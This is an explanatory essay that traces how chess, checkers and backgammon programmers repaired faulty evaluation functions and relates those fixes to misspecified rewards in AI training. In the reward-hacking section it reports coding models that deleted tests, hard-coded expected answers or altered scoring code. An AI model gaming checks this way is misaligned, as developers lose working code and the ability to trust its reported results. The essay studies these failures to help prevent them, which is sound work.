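# What decades of tuning game evaluation functions teach about repairing misspecified objectives

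## What an evaluation function does and why it can be wrong

An evaluation function is a formula or neural network that scores a game position without playing the game out. Programs for chess, checkers and Go choose moves that lead to positions with high scores, so the score is a proxy for winning, though rarely an exact one. A program with a faulty evaluation function plays badly, often in a recognisable way, and programmers have been tracing bad play to its cause and fixing it since the 1950s. Designers of general AI systems now face a problem that looks similar. They train a system to maximise a numerical reward, and the system sometimes earns a high reward by doing something nobody wanted. Whether the old repairs help with the new problem depends on some fairly fine distinctions, most of which a small example can show.

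### Scoring positions and picking a move

Suppose a chess program scores positions by two measurable properties, called features. Material is the total value of White's pieces minus the total value of Black's, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Mobility is the number of legal moves White has minus the number Black has. Each feature has a weight, which sets how much it counts in the score. Material has a weight of 1 and mobility a weight of 0.1. Positive scores favour White.

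In position A, White has a rook, a bishop and five pawns (13 points) against Black's rook, knight and four pawns (12 points). White has 22 legal moves and Black has 27, so the score is 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = +0.5. In position B, Black still has a fifth pawn, so material is level, but White has 31 legal moves to Black's 19, and the score is 0 + 0.1 × 12 = +1.2. The formula ranks B higher because it counts ten extra legal moves as worth one pawn, and we can't tell from the arithmetic whether that is sensible in chess.

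One move earlier for each side, White can either capture that fifth pawn or put the bishop on an active square. In this simplified example, Black has only two replies to each. After the capture, Black's replies lead to A or to a similar position C. After the bishop move, they lead to B or to position D, where Black has taken the bishop.

| Position | White's move | Material | Mobility | Score, mobility weight 0.1 | Score, mobility weight 0.4 |
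|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | captures pawn | +1 | −5 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| C | captures pawn | +1 | −2 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| B | moves bishop | 0 | +12 | +1.2 | +4.8 |
| D | moves bishop | −3 | +10 | −2.0 | +1.0 |

With the weight at 0.1, a program that aimed for the position with the best score would move the bishop to try to reach B. Samuel (1959) pointed out in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that this approach requires the opponent's cooperation. Minimax search instead looks ahead on the assumption that each side picks the move best for itself by the program's scores. Black will choose the lower score in each pair, so the capture is worth +0.5 and the bishop move −2.0, and the program captures the pawn. This search is two plies deep, where a ply is one move by one player. Deeper searches alternate the same minimum and maximum further down the tree.

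The last column shows the effect of a bad weight. At 0.4, the capture scores −1.0 and the bishop move +1.0, so the program passes up the pawn and gives up a bishop for some extra legal moves. The search worked correctly both times. The one wrong weight caused the blunder and will probably cause similar sacrifices in game after game.

### Why programs need a score at all

A program that could search to the end of every game would need no weights. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) explains why it can't. Chess has no hidden information and no dice, so every position is a win for White, a draw or a win for Black, provided both sides play perfectly. An exact evaluation function would return +1, 0 or −1 for these outcomes, and a program that had one would need to look only one ply ahead. Such a function is known for some games. In Nim, where players remove matches from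 piles, the player about to move loses against correct play if the pile sizes, written in binary one above another, have an even number of ones in every column.

The only known general way to find the exact value of a chess position is to work backwards from the ends of all possible games. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves each gives about 10<sup>120</sup> variations. A machine that examined one variation per microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. A table listing the right move for every position would also be impractical, because it would need about 10<sup>43</sup> entries.

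So Shannon proposed stopping the search early and scoring the positions at its edge with a weighted sum. The formula in the example above is a cut-down version of Shannon's, which also gave the king a value of 200, so that checkmate outweighs everything else, and took off half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn. Shannon described the weights for pawn faults and mobility as rough estimates. The maxims behind them ("other things being equal", a rook is worth five pawns) are generalisations from many games, and Shannon expected that a counterexample exists for probably any of them. There is also a restriction on where the formula applies. Halfway through an exchange of queens, one side is briefly a queen ahead, and a program that stops to count at that moment gets a nonsensical answer. (A related fault, the horizon effect, arises when a program postpones a loss until just past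 the last ply it examines.)

An approximate score can separate easy wins from hard ones, which the exact function doesn't do. Against a fallible opponent, it is easy to win when a queen up and hard when only a pawn up. Shannon's formula gives these positions different scores, while the exact function may return +1 for both. The formula's score is therefore closer to an estimate of the chance of winning between players who make mistakes than to an estimate of the exact function's value.

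Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, made that reading explicit and measured it. Slater took the value of any type of position to be (w − b)/(w + d + b), where w, d and b count the White wins, draws and Black wins that followed from it. In master games played between 1914 and the 1930s, an extra pawn at move 20 was worth +0.27 when White had it and −0.21 when Black did. In 380 games where material was still level at that stage, the average result rose almost linearly with the advantage in mobility. However, these features predicted single games poorly. Sorting games into wins, draws and losses at random gave 89 error points per hundred games, while sorting them by mobility gave 63, and by mobility and material together 55. No formula could remove all of that error, since players sometimes lose positions they should have won.

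Slater concluded that a computer might play tolerable chess if, beyond immediate tactical tasks, it maximised its mobility advantage. That inference has a gap, because the masters in his sample were trying to win, not to maximise their legal moves. Well-placed pieces tend to have many moves, so mobility and winning were correlated in their games. The correlation may not hold for a program that maximises mobility directly. Such a program may reach positions no master would allow, where it has many legal moves but no good ones.

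### The result, the estimate and the move

The final result, the evaluation and the move are easy to confuse. The final result is the win, draw or loss that the rules assign, and it defines success. The evaluation estimates that result from a position in mid-game. The program chooses its move by maximising the estimate, usually through a search. When a program loses from a good position, the fault may lie in the estimate or in the search, but not in the final result, because the rules define it. Programmers can therefore test a changed evaluation by playing games and counting wins, or by converting the score into Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score.

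Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, has the same division under different names. In the *Introduction* to Sutton and Barto's textbook, the reward defines the goal and a "value function" predicts how much reward will follow from a given state. The system uses these predictions to choose its actions, and their only purpose is to help it obtain more reward. An evaluation function is a value function in this sense, not a reward, although a program tries to maximize both.

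*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of the textbook, gives the natural rewards for chess as +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for everything else. It warns against adding rewards for captures, because the learner might find a way to take pieces even if doing so loses the game. (One kind of added term, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best play unchanged.) Shannon's values of 9, 5, 3, 3 and 1 are reasonable as an evaluation, where the 9 for a queen is a prediction that a run of lost games can refute. Used as rewards, the same numbers no longer predict anything. The learner gets its 9 points for the queen whatever happens afterwards, and a lost game doesn't show that the reward was a mistake unless losing carries a larger penalty.

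An estimate in an evaluation function becomes a goal when nothing outside it can correct it, even if its place in the code stays the same. Samuel's checkers program is an example. Its official aim was to win, and the main term in its evaluation was the difference in the number of pieces. The program could learn which other terms to use and how much to weight them, but Samuel fixed the sign of the piece term by hand. With the sign reversed, Samuel noted, the program plays "give-away" checkers, and learning only makes it better at giving pieces away. He therefore counted the sign among the instructions that define the machine's task.

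### Rewards as proxies

A reward function is the rule that gives a learning system the numbers it is trained to maximise. The rules of chess supply one. Nothing comparable exists for "answer this question helpfully" or "fix this bug properly", so designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of what they want. The proxy is sometimes an automatic check, but often it is a reward model, a network trained to predict human or other judgements and used to assign rewards. In the usual procedure, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers collect people's preferences, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model on the scores the reward model gives its outputs. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective".

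Reward hacking means scoring highly on the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a developer might give an AI system a program with a bug and reward it if a set of tests passes afterwards. The purpose is a correct fix, which passing the tests only approximates (Gui, *Coding or Cheating?*, 2026). The system can also pass by deleting the tests, or by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports models that raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. When Gui gave coding models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, in an environment stripped of every copy of the answer, nearly every model still searched for the existing fix.

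*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a quantity that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary way of behaving, called the base policy. It defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that brings less true reward than the base policy did. For Slater's mobility statistics, the base policy is the masters' play. A program that maximised mobility and scored worse than the masters would be hacking the proxy by this definition, even though the correlation in the data was real.

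Even a carefully chosen proxy can usually be hacked in principle. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward, and proves that hardly any proxy qualifies. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as the weights. If two such sums have different weights, some change in behaviour raises the first and lowers the second, unless they rank all behaviour identically or one of them is constant. The result covers all possible policies, including randomised ones, but it doesn't show that training will find the harmful change. A hackable proxy may still work well for a weak optimiser that never gets near such a change.

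### Wrong weights and wrong goals

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' division of proxy errors into misweighting, ontological and scope errors, all of which have counterparts in chess. The mobility weight of 0.4 was a misweighting. Counting legal moves to measure how active the pieces are is an ontological error, because it substitutes a different quantity for the one that matters. Scoring a position in the middle of a queen exchange resembles a scope error, because the measurement covers too short a stretch of the game. In chess, each of these errors eventually causes the program to miss wins it should have had.

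Some faults in the rewards of general AI systems look just as repairable. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give its chatbot a "Nerdy" persona. The reward model scored outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures above comparable outputs that didn't, and the chatbots trained on it began mentioning goblins excessively. A chess programmer would recognise this as a feature that should have had no weight. But no table of wins and losses exposed the fault, so people had to notice the goblins and judge that there were too many. It is much harder to notice confident answers that are subtly wrong.

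*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes machines that choose moves by weighting material and mobility, and then machines that also revise those weights between games to fit the record of wins and losses. Wiener then applies the same method to nuclear war, with war games as the training material because nobody could survive gathering enough experience of real nuclear war. If the rules for victory in the war game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even though the country does not survive. Fitting the weights more closely to the record would not help, because the record itself counts the wrong outcomes as wins. Wiener therefore insists that we be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Chess programmers do not have to specify that purpose themselves, because the rules of chess define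 what counts as a win.

An evaluation function is thus a proxy for a known goal, while the reward for a general AI system may misstate the goal itself. It therefore matters where the correcting information in each of the game programmers' repairs came from. A repair that compares estimates with final results can be used on a general AI system only if there is a substitute for the final result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking a trained system against human judgements that were not used to train its reward model, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests, because a high score from the reward model is not enough. These checks can catch many problems, but they are also proxies, and a developer who tunes a system until it passes them is optimising for them too.

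## Faults in hand-set evaluations and their correction

The oldest way to repair an evaluation function is by hand. A programmer sees the program make a bad move, works out which part of the formula caused it, and rewrites that part. Changing a weight is often not enough, because the fault may lie in what a feature measures or in how the formula combines it with other features.

### Winning positions without progress

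Samuel's checkers program stored positions from its games, with their scores, for later use. Two kings against one is a win from almost every arrangement, and after enough games the program would have stored nearly all of these arrangements as wins. When it looked ahead from such an ending, every move led to a stored win and scored the same, although perhaps only one made progress. The program could therefore move its kings around indefinitely, staying in winning positions without finishing the game.

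The stored scores were correct but didn't distinguish a near win from a distant one. Samuel solved this by shrinking a score slightly each time the search passed it back by one ply. Suppose a win is worth 1,000 and each ply moves the score 1 point closer to zero. A win five plies away then scores 995 and a win nine plies away 991, so the program takes the shorter route. Losses at the same distances score −995 and −991, so it chooses the slower loss, which gives the opponent more time to make a mistake. Samuel called this a "sense of direction" and blamed the lack of it for the failure of several early attempts at learning.

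The deduction has to be small enough that it only breaks ties. At 100 points per ply, a win ten plies away would score no better than a draw, and the program would choose quick, minor gains over a slow victory.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, enforced that condition strictly. Its endgame databases used one bit per position, recording only whether the position was lost. As Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) explain in *Deep Blue*, the program scored each of these positions in two parts. The known result came first, and the ordinary evaluation only decided between positions with the same result, so even a badly designed evaluation could not outweigh the result. The same arrangement would be attractive for the reward of a general AI system, but it needs a trustworthy result to put first.

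### Better measurements

Faults in an evaluation function were easier to see in backgammon than in chess. Each player races 15 pieces around a board of 24 points, moving by dice rolls. Two or more pieces on a point block the opponent from landing there. A piece alone on a point is a "blot", which the opponent can hit and send back to the start. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 ways to play each one, so deep search was impractical in the 1970s. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence-chess champion, wrote a program called BKG that scored the position after every legal play and picked the best. Because BKG looked no further ahead, mistakes in its scoring formula directly affected its choice of moves.

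Berliner (1977), in *BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon*, describes how he revised the program's measure of danger to blots. The first version added up the ground BKG would lose if the opponent hit every blot, as if each were equally likely to be hit. BKG therefore avoided leaving blots even where no enemy piece could reach them. Berliner then made the formula ignore blots with no enemy piece in front of them, which helped only a little. The large improvement came from using the distance between the pieces. An enemy three points away can hit with any roll containing a 3, with a 2 and a 1, or with a double 1, for a total of 14 of the 36 possible rolls. Later versions also checked whether the hitting piece had somewhere to land on the way and whether the enemy needed the same number to hit two blots.

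The final measure still treated every blot within range as one the opponent would want to hit. But a player may choose not to hit if doing so would break up a useful blockade. Berliner knew about this fault but did not fix it, since other gaps seemed to hurt the program's play more.

The blockade term had a different fault. To favour long blockades, it squared the length of the longest run of consecutive blocked points, so six in a row scored 36 and seven scored 49. But no piece can jump six blocked points, so the seventh adds nothing, and a program that maximised this term would use a move and two pieces just to raise its score by 13. Run length was a substitute for the difficulty of escaping. Berliner replaced the square with a table that measured this difficulty directly, by listing for each pattern of blocked points how many of the 36 rolls the trapped piece could still play. Adjusting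 the old term's weight could not have achieved this.

### Formulas that change with the position

Even a well-measured feature can matter a great deal in one position and not at all in another. In backgammon, leaving a blot on a point one hopes to occupy is a good risk early on, a worse one as the opponent's position gets stronger, and sometimes a good one again in desperate situations. Once the two sides' checkers have passed each other and only the race remains, the feature is irrelevant. A constant weight can therefore reflect only the feature's average importance.

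Berliner first tried sorting positions into classes and giving each class its own formula. In *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon* (Berliner, 1977), he reports that play improved but new problems appeared at the borders between classes. BKG would not pass through a dangerous position to reach a better class unless it had no safe alternative. It also kept enemy pieces trapped when it should have released them and won the race, because the formula for races gave no credit for trapped pieces. Berliner tried adding terms that applied only when a move crossed a border, but the same position then got different scores depending on how the program had reached it. He abandoned the method as unworkable in the long run.

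Two years later he had a general diagnosis. According to Berliner (1979), in *On the Construction of Evaluation Functions for Large Domains*, the cause was a sudden step in the score. A program will hurry across a step that raises its score, and it will put off crossing one that lowers it, even at a cost to its position. Berliner called this the blemish effect. (The Chessprogramming wiki's *Evaluation Discontinuity* describes it under that newer name.)

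*Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980) gives an example from chess, where the king belongs in a corner while many pieces remain and in the centre during the endgame. In the example, White's king is sheltered and Black's is exposed near the middle. If the players swap one more pair of pieces, the formula will switch to its endgame rules and rate Black's king as the better one. White therefore moves a rook away to avoid the swap. This makes Black's rook stronger, and the endgame arrives anyway.

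An invented example shows how the formula leads to this. Each side has two rooks and a bishop, so the pieces are worth 26 points in total, not counting pawns and kings. The formula treats a position as an endgame when this total is below 20, which changes the king term from +1.0 to −1.0 for White. White can swap a pair of rooks, which leaves 16 points, or retreat. The other terms add up to +0.3 after the swap and −0.6 after the retreat.

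| White's choice | Other terms | King term with a switch | Score with a switch | Smooth king term | Score with a smooth term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap rooks | +0.3 | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.48 | −0.18 |
| Retreat | −0.6 | +1.0 | +0.4 | −0.16 | −0.76 |

With the switch, the program retreats, giving up 0.9 of a pawn elsewhere to delay a 2.0 drop in the king term. A program playing Black would have the opposite fault and might sacrifice a whole pawn to force a rook trade.

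In the last two columns, the king term depends on how much material is left. It falls in a straight line from +1.0 at 62 points of pieces, the two sides' total at the start of the game, to −1.0 at zero, so with M points left it equals M/31 − 1. The swap now lowers the term by only 0.32, less than the 0.9 that White gains elsewhere, so the program makes the swap. The smaller penalty is reasonable, because a king in the corner does become a little worse with each exchange. White's king also scores −0.16 before the swap, so the evaluation already favours moving it towards the centre.

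A smooth transition between two evaluations can work even if nobody knows what a cornered king is worth with 26 points on the board. Berliner observed that the transition between two well-understood kinds of position can't clearly be derived from what one knows about either, but he found that the shape of the curve made little difference. This is encouraging for reward design, because a reward with a pass mark creates the same sort of step. Its designer could smooth the step to remove the incentive to hover around the mark, without working out the ideal reward for every case in between.

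Some sudden jumps in an evaluation's score are correct. Deep Blue's evaluation had a large term for pawns that the enemy king could no longer catch. Being one square too far away decides that race, so smoothing the term would have made it less accurate. A programmer has to judge whether a jump comes from the game or only from the formula.

Berliner suspected that blemishes also explained why combining pairs of features had not made Samuel's program stronger. Samuel had first reduced each feature to 0 or 1, which creates a step where the value flips, and the program may have made occasional serious errors at these steps. Berliner had seen the same kind of error in his own program.

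### The suicide construction

A formula has to multiply two features to let the importance of one depend smoothly on the other. Products are harder to control than sums. If two variables each run from 0 to 50, their product runs from 0 to 2,500 and can outweigh every other term.

Berliner illustrated another danger with an example from outside games, a program that must minimise suffering, S = I × D, where I is the intensity of pain and D is its duration. People understand that they should reduce both, but if the program can control D, the easiest way to reduce S may be to end the patient's life. Berliner used the name "suicide construction" for a term that lets a program improve its score by pushing one of the variables in a direction nobody wanted.

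He added that a large bonus for staying alive may not stop the program from recommending death. Suppose a patient's pain has intensity 8 and will last 10 days, and staying alive earns 50 points. The penalty is intensity times duration, so living scores 50 − 80 = −30. A painkiller that lowers the intensity to 6 raises the score to −10. Death cuts the duration to zero and earns no bonus, so it scores 0, and the program recommends it. A bonus of 100 would be enough for this patient, but if intensity and duration can both reach 50, the penalty can reach 2,500, and some other patient's pain will outweigh the bonus.

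Berliner's remedy was to freeze the variable. The program calculates D once, from the starting situation, and uses that value to score every option. Death now scores 0 − 80 = −80 and the painkiller still scores −10, so the program recommends the painkiller. This assumes that death doesn't count as reducing the intensity to zero. If it did, intensity would need the same protection. The drawback is that the program now ignores real improvements in the frozen variable. A treatment that ended the pain after two days would get no credit for preventing the other eight days of pain.

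This is reward hacking in the sense used earlier, and a reward designer can directly copy the repair of freezing a variable. Freezing doesn't require a table of wins and losses, as correcting a mobility weight does, but the designer must realise beforehand that the system could manipulate D and that doing so would be bad. Berliner's example is easy because the fault in the solution is obvious.

### Slowly varying coefficients

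A frozen variable is sometimes too crude, so Berliner also used quantities he called application coefficients, which the program recomputes for each position but which a few moves can hardly change. His evaluation had the form V = A₁F₁ + A₂F₂ + … + AₙFₙ, where each F is a function of the position's features and each A, which replaces a constant weight, is either a frozen variable or an application coefficient. There were usually dozens of useful F's but only about six application coefficients, which expressed things like the phase of the game or how ready a side was to attack. For chess, he suggested coefficients for the amount of material left, the size of the leader's advantage, and how easy it would be to convert that advantage into a win. The sliding king term in the table above uses the first of these.

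The product stays under control because the phase of the game changes slowly. A program can respond to the phase as the game develops, but it can't double the value of its attack by changing the phase in one move. Berliner compared this to deciding whether to take a raincoat on a hike. Checking the barometer is a better policy than the constant one of always taking the coat, and the reading won't swing wildly within a few hours.

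These coefficients can also keep a program from staying with a goal it has almost reached. In *Making Judgments*, Berliner represents the value of a goal as a semicircular hill, x² + y² = C², where x is the program's progress and y the score. Multiplying y² by a coefficient A lowers the summit from C to C/√A, so raising A from 1 to 4 halves it. If A increases as the program nears the top, the summit becomes less attractive and the program turns to other goals. With a fixed weight, the program would stay there to protect an advantage that had already served its purpose.

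### How much the new structure helped

Berliner called his method SNAC, for smoothness, nonlinearity and application coefficients. The last version without it, BKG 8.0, scored 45% on 74 problems from an intermediate textbook. BKG 9.7, which used SNAC, scored 66% on 77 problems. It also took 64% of the points in games against 8.0, which Berliner considered an extreme margin in a game with so much luck. His 1980 paper, which also counts games by version 9.8, gives 61% or 62%. BKG 8.0 had taken 56% of the points against the best commercial backgammon computer, and an early SNAC version took 78% over 100 games.

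The textbook comparison favoured the older program, because Berliner had used those problems to set some of its parameters but had not used them for 9.7. However, 9.7 had about eight more months of work than the 30 that went into 8.0, and Berliner estimated that the later versions contained 15–20% more backgammon knowledge. He insisted that this "in no way could account for the difference". He may have been right, but he reported no test of the new knowledge in the old structure, or of the new structure without the new knowledge. The results show that the changes together were a clear improvement, but the specific errors at the borders between classes are better evidence for smoothness than the percentage scores are.

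In July 1979, Berliner's program BKG 9.8 beat the world backgammon champion, Luigi Villa, by 7 points to 1. Berliner analyzed the match and found that Villa had played better but the program had rolled better dice.

Berliner also stopped tuning BKG on textbook problems. Many of them involved positions that rarely arose, and the book's answers were often wrong, so a version that matched every answer would have copied the book's mistakes. The problems had been more useful for diagnosis. When Berliner sorted an earlier version's failures by the knowledge each problem required, he found that it had solved all five simple endings but earned only half a point on six problems in advanced defence, so he knew what to write next.

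### Deep Blue's 8,000 features

Deep Blue took hand-written evaluation about as far as anyone could in the 1990s. In February 1996 it lost a match to Kasparov 4–2. The match was tied after four games, but *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that Kasparov then found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. The team decided that the search was good enough and spent most of the next 15 months on the evaluation. They redesigned the chess chip, increasing the number of features from about 6,400 to over 8,000. Several of the new features addressed specific faults seen in the Kasparov games and in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

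The *New York Times* article *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997) describes how Benjamin played position after position against Deep Blue and filled notebooks with notes on its weaknesses, which the programmer Joe Hoane then turned into code. Benjamin noticed that Deep Blue exchanged pawns too early whenever the exchange would open a file (a column of the board) for a rook. The formula rewarded a rook on an open file, so the program opened the file at once. A strong player would often wait, because the rook is already well placed and the exchange will still be available later. Benjamin's solution was to award points for the rook before the file opened.

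Campbell and colleagues describe what appears to be the resulting rule. If the pawn blocking a rook is in a position to capture an enemy pawn, the rook gets about half the value of an open file. If an open file is worth 20 points, the exchange used to add all 20 at once, but now the rook has 10 beforehand and the exchange adds the other 10. Like Berliner's smoothing, the repair puts a halfway stage into what had been a single step. Campbell and colleagues say the feature was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

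Other parts of the design also match Berliner's devices, including their drawbacks. Deep Blue scaled the value of king safety by the material on the board, so it fell as the players exchanged pieces. This gave the program a good reason to trade when its own king was the less safe one. Many other values were frozen variables, set only once at the start of each search. Some of them no longer suited the position in lines where the queens were exchanged. The team thought that recalculating them after such changes would probably have helped greatly, but it took too long.

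Putting a repair in the wrong place could cause new faults. An earlier machine, Deep Thought 2, had evaluation hardware that couldn't recognise bishops of opposite colours, a feature that makes draws much more likely. The team patched this in software, which slowed the machine down and produced odd results where the software search handed over to the hardware. They kept the patch because the knowledge it added mattered more than these problems.

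With thousands of features, it was hard to tell which ones needed attention. One of the team's tools used hill climbing, which nudges a weight, keeps the change if the results improve, and repeats until no small change helps. The team used it to look for "noisy" features, whose exact weights seemed to make little difference and didn't settle. The team hypothesized that these features lacked context. Suppose a rook on an open file is worth half a pawn when it can advance safely and nothing when it can't. Any single weight is then too low for some positions and too high for others, so changing it fixes some moves and spoils others, and the best value depends on which positions are in the test.

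The tool flagged piece mobility, king safety and rooks on files, among other features, and the team revised all three substantially. The new table for rooks on files distinguished 192 combinations of circumstances for each side, such as whether an enemy pawn stood on the file and whether the opponent guarded its far end. The tool could show only that something was probably missing, so a person still had to work out what it was. The team also set most of the weights by hand, but adjusted those for the pawns sheltering the king with a method that learns from expert moves.

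Deep Blue won the 1997 match 3½–2½. It had new features and more than twice as many chips as in 1996, and six games are far too few to separate the effect of the features from that of the extra speed.

### Seeing the fault and explaining it

"Chess computers optimize precisely what their programmers tell them to optimize," Hsu wrote, so they sometimes do strange things that no human player would. Correcting these requires knowledge that isn't in chess books, since no author thinks to warn readers about mistakes that people don't make. In his slides for *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu described the aim as having an evaluation term for every known computer weakness and a way to add terms for new ones. Adding a new term requires someone to recognise that the play is bad and someone to explain why in a form that a programmer can use.

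An expert may find it easier to judge a position than to explain the judgment. Frederick Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser, once showed the grandmaster Walter Browne a position in which both sides had equal material and controlled the same number of squares. Browne said that White was winning because White controlled more space. When Friedel pointed out that the numbers were the same, Browne replied that some of the squares didn't matter. Two years later the former world champion Max Euwe gave the same verdict and the same reason. Neither gave Friedel a rule for telling which squares mattered. Samuel had met the same problem in checkers, where he could not define some of the concepts that experts seemed to use.

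Faults are easier to find when the formula is readable. When BKG made a surprising move in its last game against Villa, Berliner could list the terms behind it. The move scored 46 points more than an alternative for containing an enemy piece and 16 more for attack, with smaller losses on four other terms. If the move had been a blunder, the list would have shown him where to look. He hoped that the program would eventually identify its own faulty functions.

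A weaker player can sometimes recognise a stronger one's mistakes. By 1997, a reduced version of Deep Blue was beating the project's own grandmasters by better than three to one, yet people like Benjamin had been able to point to specific errors in its evaluations. This is a hopeful precedent for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. But the grandmasters were still close enough in strength to understand most of what they saw, and they could check an objection by playing on. Kasparov, who was stronger than any of them, said after losing to Deep Blue that he knew what he had done wrong but not what the computer had done wrong or right.

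## Correcting a reward by adding terms

Berliner and the Deep Blue team were repairing estimates of who would win. One could object to drawing any lesson about rewards from their work, because adding a term to a reward changes the goal itself rather than a forecast of whether it will be reached.

The objection is right about most added terms, but one kind lets a designer put an estimate into a reward without changing which behaviour is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out what form such a term has to take.

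### Terms that cancel out

Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the learner moves from a state s to a state s', add

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to its ordinary reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step the learner has to wait for it (at γ = 1 there is no discounting). Over a game that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the added terms come to

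[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The terms for each later state before the last cancel in the same way, leaving only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If a finished game has a potential of zero, that leaves −Φ(s₀). The learner doesn't choose where it starts, so the added terms shift the total for every policy (way of behaving) by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added term may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

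Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had run into the problem a year earlier, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, when they tried to train a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and reach a distant goal. At first they rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

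*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, reduces the bicycle example to four places in a row with the goal beyond the last. The rider loses 1 point for each move between places and earns 100 for the final move to the goal. To speed up learning, the designer might add a bonus of 3 for each move forward, or might instead give the four places potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and the goal 9. With these potentials, a move forward between places gains 3 and a move back loses 3. The table compares the undiscounted totals for a rider who goes straight to the goal and one who steps back and forward again 50 times on the way.

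| Reward | Straight to the goal | With 50 detours |
|---|---|---|
| No added term | 97 | −3 |
| Bonus for moving forward | 106 | 156 |
| Potential | 106 | 6 |

The bonus makes every detour earn a point, so the best plan is never to arrive. With the potential instead, the detours reduce the total reward by 100 points, as they did under the original reward.

A material count can go into a chess learner's reward in the same two ways. Suppose Black has a pawn that is about to become a queen. White can take the pawn now, or let it promote and take the queen. A bonus for each capture gives 1 point for the pawn and 9 for the queen, so a learner playing White will let pawns through to collect the larger bonus. If the material difference is instead a potential, White loses 8 points when the pawn promotes and gains 9 by capturing the queen. The net gain is 1, the same as for taking the pawn. If White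 wins a queen but is then checkmated, the potential drops back to zero at the end of the game, so White gives back the 9 points and is left with only the −1 for losing.

When the program could manipulate a variable, Berliner froze it. A potential lets the learner raise the variable, because the learner loses the gain when the variable falls.

The designer still has to choose Φ. Klassen's slides show that the added terms lower the best achievable reward from any state s by exactly Φ(s), so if Φ were the true value of every state, there would be nothing left to learn. The ideal potential for chess is therefore Shannon's exact evaluation function, and an ordinary evaluation function is a practical substitute. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner that starts with Φ as its estimate of each state's value, and receives no extra reward,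 makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the added terms. An evaluation function added to a reward in this form is therefore still only an estimate, which experience can correct.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that the benefit of potential-based reward shaping depends on the learner's initial value estimates and on the ordinary rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can increase the benefit.

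A more serious limitation is that potential-based terms can't repair a wrong reward, because they never change which policy is best. If a coding model can earn its reward by deleting the tests, doing so is still optimal after a potential-based term is added. The theorem guarantees that hints added in this form to a correct reward leave the best policy unchanged, but fixing a wrong reward requires terms without that guarantee.

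### Rewards for planners that can't see far enough

The theorem is about best policies, which a limited program may be unable to find. A chess program that looked eight plies ahead and scored only wins, draws and losses would give most opening moves the same score. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, asked whether a limited agent would serve its designer better with a reward that differed from the designer's goal.

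Sorg and colleagues' agent was a simulated bird in a grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another corridor. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. Finding the way to a worm could require looking eight moves ahead, so a bird that planned fewer moves often saw no reward and wandered at random. The researchers added a reward for actions that the bird hadn't taken recently from the same spot, then searched by simulation for the weights that led to the most worms eaten.

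The new reward made no difference for birds that couldn't plan at all or for those that planned eight or more moves ahead. It greatly helped the birds in between. In some cases, a bird with the tuned reward ate at least as many worms as one that planned two moves deeper but was rewarded only for worms.

In a second experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but could see the worm only when standing on it. With a reward for eating worms alone, it ate fewer than one worm per 100,000 steps, while a bird moving at random ate about 600. With the tuned reward, which put a weight of 0.989 on novelty and 0.147 on eating, it ate about 7,450. A bird that could keep track of where it had already looked ate about 11,500.

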